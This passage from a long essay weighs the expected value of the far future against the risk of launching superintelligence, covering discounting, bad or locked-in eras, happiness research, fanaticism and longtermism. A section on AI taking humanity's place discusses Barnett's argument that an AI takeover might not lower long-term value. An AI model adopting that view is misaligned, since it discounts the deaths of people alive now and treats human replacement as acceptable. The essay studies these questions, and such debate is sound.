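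The 0.28% limit is much lower than Jones's limits, even though returns diminish faster in Jones's model. This is because Growiec and Prettner's model puts people closer to maximum utility. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which puts utility at 99.5% of its maximum. The 47,000 figure seems far too high, since Jones puts American living standards at only about 50 times those of the least developed countries. If people consumed 50 times the subsistence level, the limit on the risk of immediate extinction would be about 9%, and certain extinction would be acceptable after about 82 years.

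Their case for spending more on safety depends less on this number. With logarithmic utility, people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. If their consumption started at 50 times subsistence, the figure would still be about 75%.

Growiec and Prettner also leave out longer lives, which have the largest effect in Jones's model. They acknowledge that AI could reduce other risks to humanity, but think the risk from AI itself is several orders of magnitude larger. On either model, someone who expects AI to make people rich but not to cure ageing should accept very little risk, unless returns to wealth diminish slowly. Expecting a cure could justify accepting far more.

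### Does nearly all the value come in the near future?

Phil Goetz took discounting to its extreme in *Rationalists don’t care about the future*. Imagine a civilisation that spreads from the centre of the galaxy at the speed of light and instantly makes the best possible use of every star it reaches. In a flat galaxy, the number of stars grows roughly with the square of the time. Goetz took a discount rate from returns on investment, which roughly double money every ten years, so each decade counts for half as much as the one before. The value of year t is then proportional to

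t² · 2^(−t/10)

The square's proportional growth rate keeps falling while the discount rate does not, so discounting eventually outweighs the growth. Goetz concluded that the first ten years contain 96.7% of the total value, and that someone who maximises discounted utility has almost no reason to leave Earth.

The percentages are reversed. The first ten years contain 3.3% of the value, and about 97% comes later. Half of the total arrives by year 39 and 99% by year 121. The main conclusion still holds, because very little value is left for the millions of years afterwards. But this depends heavily on the discount rate. At 0.1% a year, the same formula would take about 8,400 years to reach 99%.

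Goetz then supposed that minds run 100 times faster than ours and discount by the time they experience. In that case, 99% of the value would arrive within 1.2 calendar years, before a civilisation starting from a place like Earth could reach the nearest stars. But those 1.2 years would contain 121 years of experience, so the horizon would be no shorter for the people living through it.

For fast minds, it matters a great deal whether the discount applies to experienced time or calendar time. At a discount of 3% per experienced year, an endless life is worth 33 experienced years, which a mind running 1,000 times faster than ours would get through in 12 days. At 3% per calendar year, the same life is worth 33,000 experienced years. The argument from weakening personal connections favours discounting by experienced time, because people change through what they experience. An argument from market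 returns has to begin with calendar time, because banks pay interest by the calendar.

Market returns are also weak evidence of pure time preference. A commenter on Goetz's post pointed out that investors would behave the same way if they cared only about something they planned to buy in the distant future. At Goetz's rate of return, a dollar today becomes two dollars in ten years, so even a perfectly patient investor would prefer a dollar today to $1.50 in ten years. Another commenter attributed the preference for earlier benefits to people's doubt that they will still be alive in a century, which longer lives would reduce.

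Goetz allowed that the distant future could still matter if value grew exponentially forever, perhaps through endless discoveries or some loophole in physics. At Goetz's discount rate, value would have to grow by about 7% a year. After a thousand years, each year would have to be worth about 10^30 times as much as a year now.

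## What if life after the singularity is bad, or not human?

A long era multiplies harm as well as good. In the basic formula, more years can never lower the total, because the era is either good or worth nothing. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that each year of the era is worth +2 and a 10% chance that each year is worth −20, because vast numbers of people or other minds suffer. The expected value per year is

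0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−20) = −0.2

so every added year makes the total worse. An era of 1,000 years is worth −200, and an era of a million years is worth −200,000. If ten years of ordinary life come first, they add 10, which an era of 50 years is enough to cancel.

A longer era increases the size of the total without changing its sign, but a small change in the odds can reverse the sign. If the chance of the bad era were 9% instead of 10%, the expected value would be +0.02 per year, or +20,000 over a million years.

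The figure of −20, compared with +2 for a good year, depends partly on how much weight suffering gets. In a note to *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill estimates that harms such as suffering should count for about four to ten times as much as equal amounts of happiness. A year with as much suffering as a good year has happiness would then be worth between −8 and −20. MacAskill still suspects that making good futures better is usually a higher priority than preventing vast suffering, because he expects missed opportunities to be more common than great harms and thinks the harms are hard to prevent.

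In the example, though, preventing harm is worth far more than preventing extinction. Moving one percentage point of probability from the bad era to the good one adds 0.22 a year, compared with 0.02 for moving it from extinction to the good era. If the relative odds of a good and a bad era stay the same, preventing extinction lowers the total, because the average era has negative value.

Bad eras might also be shorter than good ones, since tyrannies often collapse. In the example, the total is positive if the bad era lasts less than 90% as long as the good one. But Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) gives reasons to think that advanced AI could make a bad regime last. A government could train an AI to enforce its constitution, store copies in several places, and reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. Rulers might also stop dying, and MacAskill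 imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

Such a regime might not need to watch its citizens, because it could design them to approve of it. Goetz suggests that people could leave a life not worth living, but that wouldn't protect these citizens, since they wouldn't want to leave. Whether their years count as +2 or −20 then depends on whether a good life means getting what one wants or something more.

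### Can happiness stay high for thousands of years?

An era that starts out good may not stay good. No one has lived for a thousand years, so the evidence about happiness covers decades at most, and much of it is about money.

*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) used 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults about how they felt at the time. Both their feelings and their satisfaction with life rose linearly with the logarithm of income, and neither levelled off above $75,000, contrary to some earlier research. On this pattern, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, so becoming about a thousand times richer, which takes ten doublings, adds only ten times as much as doubling income once.

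Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, finds the same pattern within and between countries, with no clear point at which more money stops helping. If incomes grew at a steady rate, h1 would therefore rise by about the same amount each year, then level off when growth stopped. Growth must stop at some point, since at 2% a year people would be about 400 million times richer after a thousand years.

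The measured gains are also modest. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*, people on low incomes rated their satisfaction with life just above 4 on a 7-point scale, and the wealthiest groups came close to 6. Suppose a score of 1 means a life worth nothing and every point counts equally. Then going from 4 to 6 makes life two-thirds better, and a perfect 7 is only twice as good as a 4. Setting h1 at 10 assumes happiness beyond what these surveys can measure.

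Richer people may be happier for reasons other than money. Lotteries provide a better test because winning is random. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) found that winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, with no sign that the effect was fading. This is good evidence against the idea that people soon get used to any improvement. But the effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller, and a decade is only 1% of a thousand-year era.

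A whole country can also get richer without getting happier. Stevenson reports that since the early 1990s, the share of Americans who call themselves "very happy" has fallen and the share who are "not too happy" has grown, although incomes rose. One possible reason is loneliness. Americans spent an average of 60 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 20 minutes in 2020.

Whether people find life meaningful or interesting depends even less on wealth. In a survey of 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely to feel that their lives had meaning, but the difference disappeared after controlling for religion. Boredom has little connection with a country's average income. If a year must be meaningful or interesting as well as comfortable to count as good, h1 could be close to h0 even in a rich era.

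The following table shows what different patterns would do to the value of an era that begins at 2 a year, compared with 1 a year now:

| What happens to happiness | Value of a 1,000-year era | Value of a million-year era |
|---|---|---|
| It rises by 0.1 a century | 2,500 | 502 million |
| It stays at 2 | 2,000 | 2 million |
| People adapt, and half the gain over present life fades every 10 years | 1,014 | 1,000,014 |
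| People get bored, and happiness halves every century | 288 | 289 |

If people adapt completely, a long era is still valuable, but only because it contains many ordinary years. The singularity's improvement to life is worth about 14 years in total, however long the era lasts. Boredom lowers the era's value more, because it makes almost all the later years worthless. It has the same effect as discounting the future at 0.7% a year, except that the later years really are worse.

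### Could people run out of things to enjoy?

In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky argues that life after the singularity needn't become boring. Solving a complex new problem is fun, such as working out a Rubik's Cube for the first time, but solving another scrambled cube is less so. A more intelligent mind would tire of cubes sooner, because it would see that a larger, four-dimensional version was the same problem. But it would also understand new kinds of problems that people can't. Similarly, humans get bored with puzzles that would occupy an ape for years, yet we have more to interest us than apes do.

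Yudkowsky suspects that the supply of enjoyable problems grows exponentially as intelligence increases in equal steps. Suppose that a present-day mind would take 1,000 years to use up everything that interests it, and that each step doubles the supply. Ten steps would then provide enough for about a million years. He opposes the pessimistic view that each equal addition to the supply requires intelligence to double. If each doubling added only 1,000 years, a million years would require intelligence to grow by a hopelessly large factor of about 10^300.

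Yudkowsky admits he has no mathematical proof, and his evidence is the single step from apes to humans. Even so, the difference between ten steps and a factor of 10^300 shows how much depends on this relationship. If he is right, h1 could stay at 2 for a very long time, but not forever, because a mind with a finite memory must eventually repeat itself.

New problems alone might not make a life good. Yudkowsky thinks people would also have to care about solving them, which may require changing human emotions. He rejects two easier changes: stimulating the brain's pleasure centre directly, and removing the capacity for boredom so that someone could happily spend a thousand years carving table legs. A planner who counted only pleasant feelings would have no reason to reject either.

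Some things people value now could also become rare. In a world without danger, nobody could save the life of someone they love. Yudkowsky suggests that people could still help one another in elaborate games, but only if the players minded losing. That would mean keeping a little unhappiness on purpose, and he isn't sure it would be worth it.

### How good compared with the best possible future?

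An era can be pleasant and still fall far short of what it could have been. *Better Futures* measures the future's quality as a percentage of the best feasible future, meaning one that would come about only if things went exceptionally well. MacAskill's main example has an 80% chance of survival and, given survival, a future 10% as good as the best. The expected value is

0.8 × 10% = 8%

of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making the future perfect, with survival still at 80%, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72. There is thus 36 times as much to gain from quality as from survival. Improving the quality from 10% to just 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all the risk.

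The length of the era cancels out here, as it does in other comparisons between ways of improving the same future. The result depends on the 10% figure, which many readers will find surprisingly low for a future where nothing has obviously gone wrong.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, defends such low figures. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace on an unspoiled Earth and beyond, with minimal suffering among animals or machines. They then list ways a rich and contented future could still miss most of its potential. Its inhabitants might own conscious digital minds and treat them as tools. A few people might claim all the resources in space. If value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, as on the total view, even a civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one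 20-billionth of the value it could by settling every galaxy within reach.

History gives some support to this worry. Slavery and the subjugation of women were normal for thousands of years, and often even the victims didn't see them as wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people today are making similar mistakes, for example in how they treat farm animals, and that people in the future could make others without noticing.

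One such mistake could remove most of the future's value if that value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety. A future that scores 100% on four factors and 1% on a fifth is worth 1% of the maximum. When Moorhouse and MacAskill multiply five factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the average result is about 0.03. The 75th percentile is 0.034, about 7% of the 99.9th percentile (0.48).

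Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) adds that a world that only just avoids a catastrophe is probably badly run in other ways. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they have saved the badly run world. The future they have saved is worth 1.9% of the best on average, compared with an average of 10% across the two worlds.

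It also argues that fewer people will work on improving the quality of the future than on preventing catastrophe. At the usual American value of a life, avoiding a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the United States is worth over $1 trillion to Americans, but hardly anyone would pay to prevent a subtle moral mistake a thousand years from now.

### Objections to aiming for quality

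MacAskill thinks that if the case for working on the quality of the future fails, the most likely reason is that nobody knows how to improve it. A government can stockpile masks for a pandemic on its own, but rules for settling space or for the rights of digital minds would need wide agreement. Early efforts could also backfire. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical review, points out that a space treaty signed now might prevent a better one that superintelligence could help write later.

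If quality is 36 times as large a problem as survival, work on it could be much less effective and still be worthwhile. But that ratio shrinks when survival is less likely. In a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill says that with quality at 10%, quality remains the larger problem only if the risk of catastrophe is below 90%. With an 80% risk, perfect quality would add 18 percentage points and certain survival would add 8, a ratio of 2.25.

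The review's strongest objection is that factors between 0 and 1 leave out futures that are worse than nothing, such as one in which people spread suffering wildlife across the universe. Allowing negative factors wouldn't solve this, since two of them would multiply to a positive result. Harm needs a separate term, as in the example with −20. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* explicitly assumes that the future is worth having on average if humanity survives. Without that assumption, making survival more likely could make things worse. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse explained that they left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and did not think them very unlikely.

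A commenter there asked why people should aim for a near-perfect future they will probably miss, when they could steadily improve the one they are likely to get. Moorhouse agreed that it could be a mistake to gamble everything on a perfect future, for example by giving one group total power and hoping it chooses well. He hopes mostly the same actions serve both aims, since concentrated power looks bad for both.

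If a common-sense utopia is worth 10% of the best feasible future, then a 20% chance of the best future and an 80% chance of extinction is worth twice as much as that utopia for certain. Few people would take that gamble. Someone who refuses may think that there is a limit to how good a future can be, and that the utopia already comes close to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that on most views with such a limit, a future close to the limit is still hard to achieve. On one such view, a future would lose at least half of its potential value if it used even one part in 10^22 of its resources for harm. That seems a better reason to doubt the view than to think poorly of the utopia.

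A low percentage also doesn't mean life is bad. Moorhouse said that a future worth one part in 100,000 of the best could still be wildly better than the world today. So h1 could be 10 in a future that *Better Futures* scores at almost zero.

### What if AI takes our place?

The basic formula also gives a failed launch a value of zero. That is reasonable for an asteroid that destroys all complex life, but Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, argues that it is wrong for AI. Machines capable of killing everyone would presumably survive. They could build a civilisation and spread through the galaxy, and their lives might be as valuable as ours. Barnett therefore thinks an AI takeover would be terrible for the eight billion people alive but wouldn't destroy the enormous future on which Bostrom's 2003 argument for caution depends.

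Barnett compares a takeover to the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next. On the total view, it shouldn't matter what species future inhabitants belong to, or whether they are made of cells or silicon. Someone who thinks it does matter is adding a preference for humans, which Barnett calls speciesist.

MacAskill agrees that anyone who thinks an AI takeover is bad for the long-term future must believe that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. He expects most readers to believe this. He adds that the era might not be empty even if humans went extinct without AI. If most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos at about 50%. With even odds on each, there is a 75% chance that someone replaces us. If the replacements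 were as good as we are, preventing human extinction would be worth 75% less in the long run than it first appears.

To include successors in the formula, let hA be the value of a year after a failed launch:

G = h0·T + s·h1·D + (1 − s)·hA·D

With the usual numbers (T = 10, s = 0.8, h0 = 1, h1 = 2 and D = 1,000), the results are:

| What follows a failed launch | hA | G | Value of one more percentage point of safety |
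|---|---|---|---|
| AIs with lives twice as good as ours would have been | 4 | 2,410 | −20 |
| AIs with lives equally good | 2 | 2,010 | 0 |
| AIs with lives half as good | 1 | 1,810 | 10 |
| Nobody, or AIs that feel nothing | 0 | 1,610 | 20 |
| AIs that suffer as much as people would have enjoyed life | −2 | 1,210 | 40 |

This calculation uses the total view. If only people alive now count, AIs that don't yet exist contribute nothing, so hA is zero however happy they would be. Barnett's case for speed rests mainly on people alive now. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Expected deaths support both choices. With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk by ten points prevents 800 million expected deaths, while about 62 million people die during a one-year delay. Cutting it by one point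 prevents 80 million, while about 620 million die during a ten-year delay.

The most common reply to Barnett is that AIs might not be conscious, in which case a galaxy full of them would be worth no more than an empty one. Barnett answers that consciousness probably depends on what a mind computes, not on what it is made of, as many people who worry about AI risk also believe. That would make conscious AI possible, but it wouldn't guarantee that the AIs that took over were conscious.

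AIs might also have worthless aims. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* assigns zero value to a future in which unfeeling AIs take over and fill space with something like paperclips. Even conscious AIs might care little about friendship, beauty or one another's happiness. Barnett says nobody has good evidence about this. An AI civilisation could be better or worse than ours, so he thinks it is best to suspend judgement. Critics object that calling a preference for human civilisation speciesist doesn't show that the two civilisations are equally valuable.

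Suspending judgement about how well AIs would live doesn't by itself justify setting hA equal to h1. If AIs are equally likely to feel nothing and to live as well as people would have, the average hA is 1. It reaches 2 only if there is also a good chance that their lives would be much better than ours. That is possible, since AIs might be able to design their own minds and desires, which people could not, but it needs a separate argument.

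In a very long era, even a small difference between hA and h1 justifies a lot of caution. If hA were 1.9, only 5% below h1, one more percentage point of safety would still be worth a delay of about a million years in a billion-year era, provided waiting was safe. Barnett argues more convincingly that a delay may not change who controls the future. If AIs are going to replace us eventually, waiting only postpones it and doesn't add the safety this calculation assumes.

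Others reply that human survival matters for its own sake. Some of Barnett's critics say they would prefer a human civilisation to an AI one that had killed everybody, even if the AIs were happy. Moorhouse describes a similar division between people who want the future to stay recognisably human and people who hope for a "worthy successor" very different from us. Preferring humans is logically consistent, but it means rejecting the total view's claim that it doesn't matter who is happy.

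How much a preference for human survival matters in a long era depends on whether it places a fixed value on survival or a value on each year of it. Suppose AIs would live as well as people, but someone values human survival as a single achievement worth 1,000. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is then worth 10, whether the era lasts a thousand years or a billion. If they instead value each year of human existence at an extra 0.5, the same increase is worth 5 in a thousand-year era and 5 million in a billion-year one.

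## Should a small chance of an enormous future decide what we do?

If we multiply value by probability, a small chance of an enormous future should decide what we do, because a long enough era makes up for any chance of success, however small. In Bostrom's now-or-never choice, the smallest chance worth gambling on is 40 years divided by the length of life after a good launch. For a life of 40 trillion years, which would end before the last stars burn out, that is one in a trillion. By this rule, people would be right to launch superintelligence at those odds, even though it would almost certainly kill them that day.

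Most people would find it absurd to let a small chance of an enormous future decide what we do, yet the idea is hard to reject because the rules that avoid it also have strange consequences.

### When the average era is infinite

Suppose that civilisation's yearly risk of ending, λ, stays constant after the singularity, but nobody knows what it is. It could be anything from 0 to 1%, with equal likelihood. For a known λ the expected length of the era is 1/λ, so the overall expected length is the average of 1/λ:

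100 × ∫ dλ/λ, from 0 to 0.01

This is infinite, because 1/λ grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

Even so, the era would probably be short. It has an even chance of ending within 160 years. Its chance of lasting t years is about 100/t when t is large, which is one in 10,000 for a million years and one in 10 million for a billion. These chances shrink so slowly that the years from one million to 10 million add about 230 years to the average, and each further tenfold increase adds another 230, without end.

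A slightly different guess makes the infinity disappear. If the risk can't be lower than one in a billion, the expected length is 100 × ln(10,000,000), or about 1,600 years. If the risk can be zero but the era must end when the stars burn out in 100 trillion years, it is about 2,800 years. Other guesses over the same range give very different answers:

| Guess about the yearly risk | Expected length |
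|---|---|
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1% | Infinite |
| The same, but never below one in a billion | 1,600 years |
| A 99% chance of the previous guess and a 1% chance that the risk is exactly one in a billion | 10 million years |
| Spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a billion to 1% | 62 million years |

The second guess gives only about a one in 10 million chance that the risk is below two in a billion, even though it seems to allow for a wide range of risks. Moving 1% of the probability below that level makes the average about 6,000 times as long. As with the earlier three-case average, the answer depends almost entirely on a part of the guess for which nobody has much evidence.

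One way to choose a shape for the distribution of lifetimes is Lindy's law, the observation that the longer something like a technology has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long alien technology might stay detectable, derives the distribution for cases where expected remaining life is proportional to age. If expected remaining life equals age, the chance of reaching x times the present age is 1/x². A 10,000-year-old civilisation would then have an expected 10,000 years left and a one in 10,000 chance of reaching a million years. The average under this law is always finite. But the law is hard to apply to an era that hasn't started, because its age could be counted from the first cities or from the singularity.

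The expected length can also be infinite if the risk keeps falling fast enough, as in the earlier example where it halved every century. Even a one in a trillion chance that the risk falls this way makes the expected length infinite, provided physics allows an endless future. But *Survival Strategies* (2008) points out that every constant risk has to disappear. If a risk of one in a billion a year always remained, civilisation would certainly end eventually, and its expected length could not exceed a billion years.

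### Fifty thousand good trades

Philosophers call it fanaticism to give up a near-certain good for a tiny chance of a vast one. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how a series of sensible choices can lead to it. Someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 0.1% chance of not working. The next ticket gives 100 years and is again 0.1% less likely to work, and the offers continue like this:

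| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.005% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than one in 10^21 |

Someone who accepts every trade will almost certainly die that night, even though each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99 and seems worth taking on its own.

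A fanatic accepts that the last ticket is better than the first. Anyone else must either refuse one of the trades or say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call the first option timidity. It means that at some point, no increase in the length of life, however large, makes up for a 0.1% lower chance of getting it. They mostly set the second option aside, though they think their arguments could reasonably make people take it more seriously.

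Timidity looks less reasonable when the changes are more gradual. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The organisers change it so that a win usually saves 10,000 lives, but one win in a hundred saves only 999. That seems much better. They keep making the same kind of change, each time multiplying the usual prize by ten and reducing the rare, smaller prize by one life. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, the final raffle must be better than the first. But a theory that is timid about saving lives can imply that no number of lives is worth the fall from 10% to 9.9%.

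Timidity can also make a decision depend on people nobody can affect. If one project would create a trillion times as many happy lives in our galaxy as another and is a trillion times as likely to succeed, it is obviously better. Yet a timid theory may not rank it higher if it would succeed only if a distant galaxy is already full of happy people, because the world would then already be so good that the extra lives would hardly count. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, makes a similar objection using events in ancient Egypt.

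Fanaticism has problems too. In the St Petersburg game, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. A fanatic who had just won would give up the winnings to play again, however large they were. The era with an unknown risk between 0 and 1% also has an infinite expected length. Someone who maximised expected years would give up a guaranteed trillion-year era for it, despite its even chance of ending within 160 years.

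Someone who prefers a tiny chance of a very long life to any sure thing should also prefer the same tiny chance of an endless life. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. These descendants can use their resources to build a finite utopia or to research ways of achieving infinite value. Fanatical descendants would probably spend nearly everything on the research, even as they became more and more certain that it would fail.

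In practice a fanatic might behave quite normally, because a flourishing civilisation is also best placed to find infinite value if there is any. But the fanatic's reasons would be strange. The main reason not to smoke, for example, might be to live long enough for someone to discover how to make life infinitely good, and the misery of lung cancer would hardly matter. This reasoning is similar to Zerner's case for avoiding restaurants.

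Wilkinson nevertheless thinks fanaticism is more plausible than the alternatives. His main example, Dyson's Wager, is a choice between spending $2,000 on bednets, which will certainly save a life, and on research into computers for the very distant future, which has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. It seems wrong to let someone die for that chance, but Wilkinson argues that people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. Jurors, for example, are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match is one in 100 as when it is one in a million. This is a good reason to distrust the intuition against fanaticism, but it is also a reason to distrust anyone's estimate that a plan has a one in a trillion chance of working.

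### How quickly does our influence fade?

The small chances discussed so far were assumptions. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney estimates what they might be for a donor with $1 million. (Longtermism is the view that what we should do depends mainly on effects in the very distant future.) The money could go to public health in poor countries, where it would produce about 10,000 QALYs, or to reducing the risk of human extinction.

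Preventing extinction has a lasting benefit only while it continues to make a difference. A later catastrophe could destroy humanity anyway. If humanity did die out, another species or an alien civilisation could eventually take its place. After either event, it no longer matters whether the donation saved humanity. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events" and assumes that they have a constant yearly chance, here called k. If Δ is the increase in humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years and v is the value of each year after that, the donation is worth

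Δ·v·(1 − e^(−k·D))/k

When D is much longer than 1/k, this is close to Δ·v/k. The effective horizon is then 1/k years, as if people discounted the future at the rate k.

Tarsney's numbers are deliberately pessimistic. If everyone alive worked only on survival for a thousand years, they could surely raise the chance of surviving that long by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so Δ is 2 × 10^−14. If people stay on Earth at roughly today's level of wellbeing, v is 6 billion QALYs a year. Δ·v is then 0.00012 QALYs a year, so the effective horizon must be about 83 million years to match the 10,000 QALYs from public health.

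The other version of the model has people settling the galaxy and then its neighbours at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people around each star:

| Yearly chance of a nullifying event (k) | QALYs if people stay on Earth | QALYs if they settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12 | 3.4 |
| 0.01% | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| 0.001% | 12 | 330 million |
| One in a million | 120 | 470 billion |
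| One in 100 million | 12,000 | 4.5 × 10^15 |

If humanity settles space, preventing extinction does more good than public health when the annual chance of a nullifying event (k) is below 0.0135%, or about one event every 7,400 years. A tenfold fall in k can multiply the value of preventing extinction by 10,000, because settlers have ten times as long to expand and can reach a thousand times the volume.

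The basic formula assumes that a good launch makes a difference for all D years. But if k is 0.001%, the difference lasts only about 100,000 years on average, even in an era of a billion years. In the version with settlement, 99% of the value comes within about a million years after the first thousand years. Tarsney therefore suggests that longtermists should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions.

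That advice depends on k, which nobody knows. Tarsney thinks that, to avoid overconfidence, we should give settlement at least a one in a thousand chance and, if it happens, give at least a one in a thousand chance that k is one in a million or lower. Multiplying these minimums gives a one in a million chance of 470 billion QALYs, which is worth about 470,000 QALYs, or 47 times as much as public health. Adding small chances of faster spacecraft and of stars surrounded by computers running 10^25 happy minds raises the minimum to 1.6 × 10^15 QALYs. A reviewer thought the chance of these last two might be as low as 10^−1000, which would make their contribution negligible. Tarsney considers that far too confident but admits that such judgements are partly subjective.

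On these figures, there is about a one in 50 quintillion chance that the donation saves humanity and that humanity then settles the stars with such a low k. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism is strong for someone willing to maximise expected value, but that it may depend on fanaticism.

How fanatical the argument is depends heavily on Δ. Tarsney also mentions an estimate that $100 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which would make Δ about one in 10 million for each million dollars. If people stay on Earth, the donation is then worth 600 QALYs for each year that its effect lasts, and it overtakes public health after 17 years. The argument no longer depends on a billion-year future, although a donor still has to care about a one in 10 million chance. A government whose decision would change the risk by several percentage points isn't relying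 on a tiny chance.

### What would it cost to limit the calculation?

If there is a limit to how good a life can be, the prospect of a longer life can't justify accepting an arbitrarily small chance of getting it. Suppose that a life of L more years is worth L/(L + 1,000) of this limit. Forty years are then worth 3.8% of it, 1,400 years 58%, and a million years 99.9%. In the now-or-never choice, nobody should accept less than a 3.8% chance of success, however long life could be afterwards.

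Diminishing returns to longer life are not enough to keep a small chance of an enormous future from dominating the decision. If people value a life as its undiscounted years raised to the power 0.74, they should still launch for a one in 1,800 chance of a million years, and for even smaller chances of longer lives. A constant discount rate sets a limit, since at 3% a year even an endless life is worth only 33 years.

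A limit can make people extremely cautious even about gambles that don't involve tiny probabilities. To adapt an example from Beckstead and Thomas, suppose a coin toss gives someone 100 trillion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. They could raise the 100 trillion years to 10^80 by accepting one more second of misery on tails. If a second of misery is as bad as a second of ordinary life is good, the formula above implies that they should refuse, because the value of 100 trillion years is already so close to the limit.

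Limits on value can also favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was good too. If the historians are right, the world is already near the limit, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. A policy that would benefit only a few people, and only if a conspiracy had hidden a terrible past, could then have the higher expected value.

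A limit on suffering is even harder to accept. The millionth year of torture doesn't seem less bad than the first.

Another rule is to ignore very small probabilities, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. In the earlier example with a 1% chance of a billion-year era, ignoring chances below 1.1% would cut the expected length from 10 million years to about 1,000, while a cutoff of 0.9% would leave it unchanged. The result also depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. If they split the billion-year era into a peaceful version and a quarrelsome one, each with a 0.5% chance, the 0.9% cutoff would exclude both.

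Beckstead and Thomas keep the result from depending on how finely the outcomes are described by instead ignoring the best and worst outcomes, up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. The result still depends on the threshold. If a chance of creating 10^80 lives fell just below it and a chance of creating a single life fell just above it, the first could be no better than the second. The rule also still counts long shots that are barely above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.001%, a 0.0011% chance of a vast enough future would outweigh any finite good.

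Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that rules for ignoring unlikely outcomes miss most of the cases that matter. Humanity already has a substantial chance of surviving, and someone who works to prevent extinction makes that chance slightly higher. Suppose you have a 49.9999% chance of winning a prize worth a million units. Raising the chance to 50.0001% adds two units of expected value, so it beats a sure gain of one. A rule that ignores unlikely outcomes doesn't affect this comparison, because winning and losing are both quite likely. But people who object to fanaticism will probably also object to giving up the sure gain for such a small increase in the chance of winning.

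If the rule also ignored small changes in probability, large groups could make bad decisions. Suppose a million donors can each reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. Together they can reduce it by one percentage point, but none would give anything if each ignored changes below one in a million. An EA Forum *Summary* of Petra Kosonen's paper on tiny probabilities likewise presents discounting them as a weaker objection to longtermism than it first appears.

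Tarsney proves that nobody can avoid fanaticism in all of these cases without giving up one of three plausible principles: that preferences shouldn't be circular, that an option with clearly better results is better, and that any outcome could be better or worse than it is. He prefers a middle position, on which it is rational either to take the long shot or to decline it. This seems the most comfortable answer for someone deciding how to spend their own money, but it gives a government little guidance.

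People may also be averse to ambiguity, which means disliking gambles whose odds are unknown. One way to act on this is to judge each option by its worst plausible odds. If civilisation's yearly risk after the singularity could be anywhere from one in a billion to 1%, this means assuming 1%, which gives a good era an expected length of only 100 years.

This cautious rule becomes fanatical when the era could be bad. Suppose a good era is worth 2 a year, and there is a one in a million chance of a bad one worth −20 a year. The least favourable case for the bad era is that it lasts a billion years. A cautious person would then value the good era at about 200 and the chance of the bad one at −20,000, so the tiny chance would decide the question, as it does for a fanatic. A more lenient rule would allow any option that is best under some plausible odds, but Beckstead and Thomas note that this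 may permit almost anything when infinite value is possible.

Being unsure which rule is right doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose someone thinks there is a 99.9% chance that value has a limit. If they weigh the two theories by probability, as they would any other uncertainty, the theory without a limit will still outweigh the other whenever the possible future is large enough. They could instead follow whichever theory they think is most likely, but then a theory they think is 49% likely would have no influence.

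### Is our universe too small to matter?

Another way to handle moral uncertainty is to imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. A theory can't win just because more would be at stake if it were true. But delegates can trade votes, and Wei Dai, a computer scientist, used the idea of such trades in 2014 to ask whether our universe is too small to care about.

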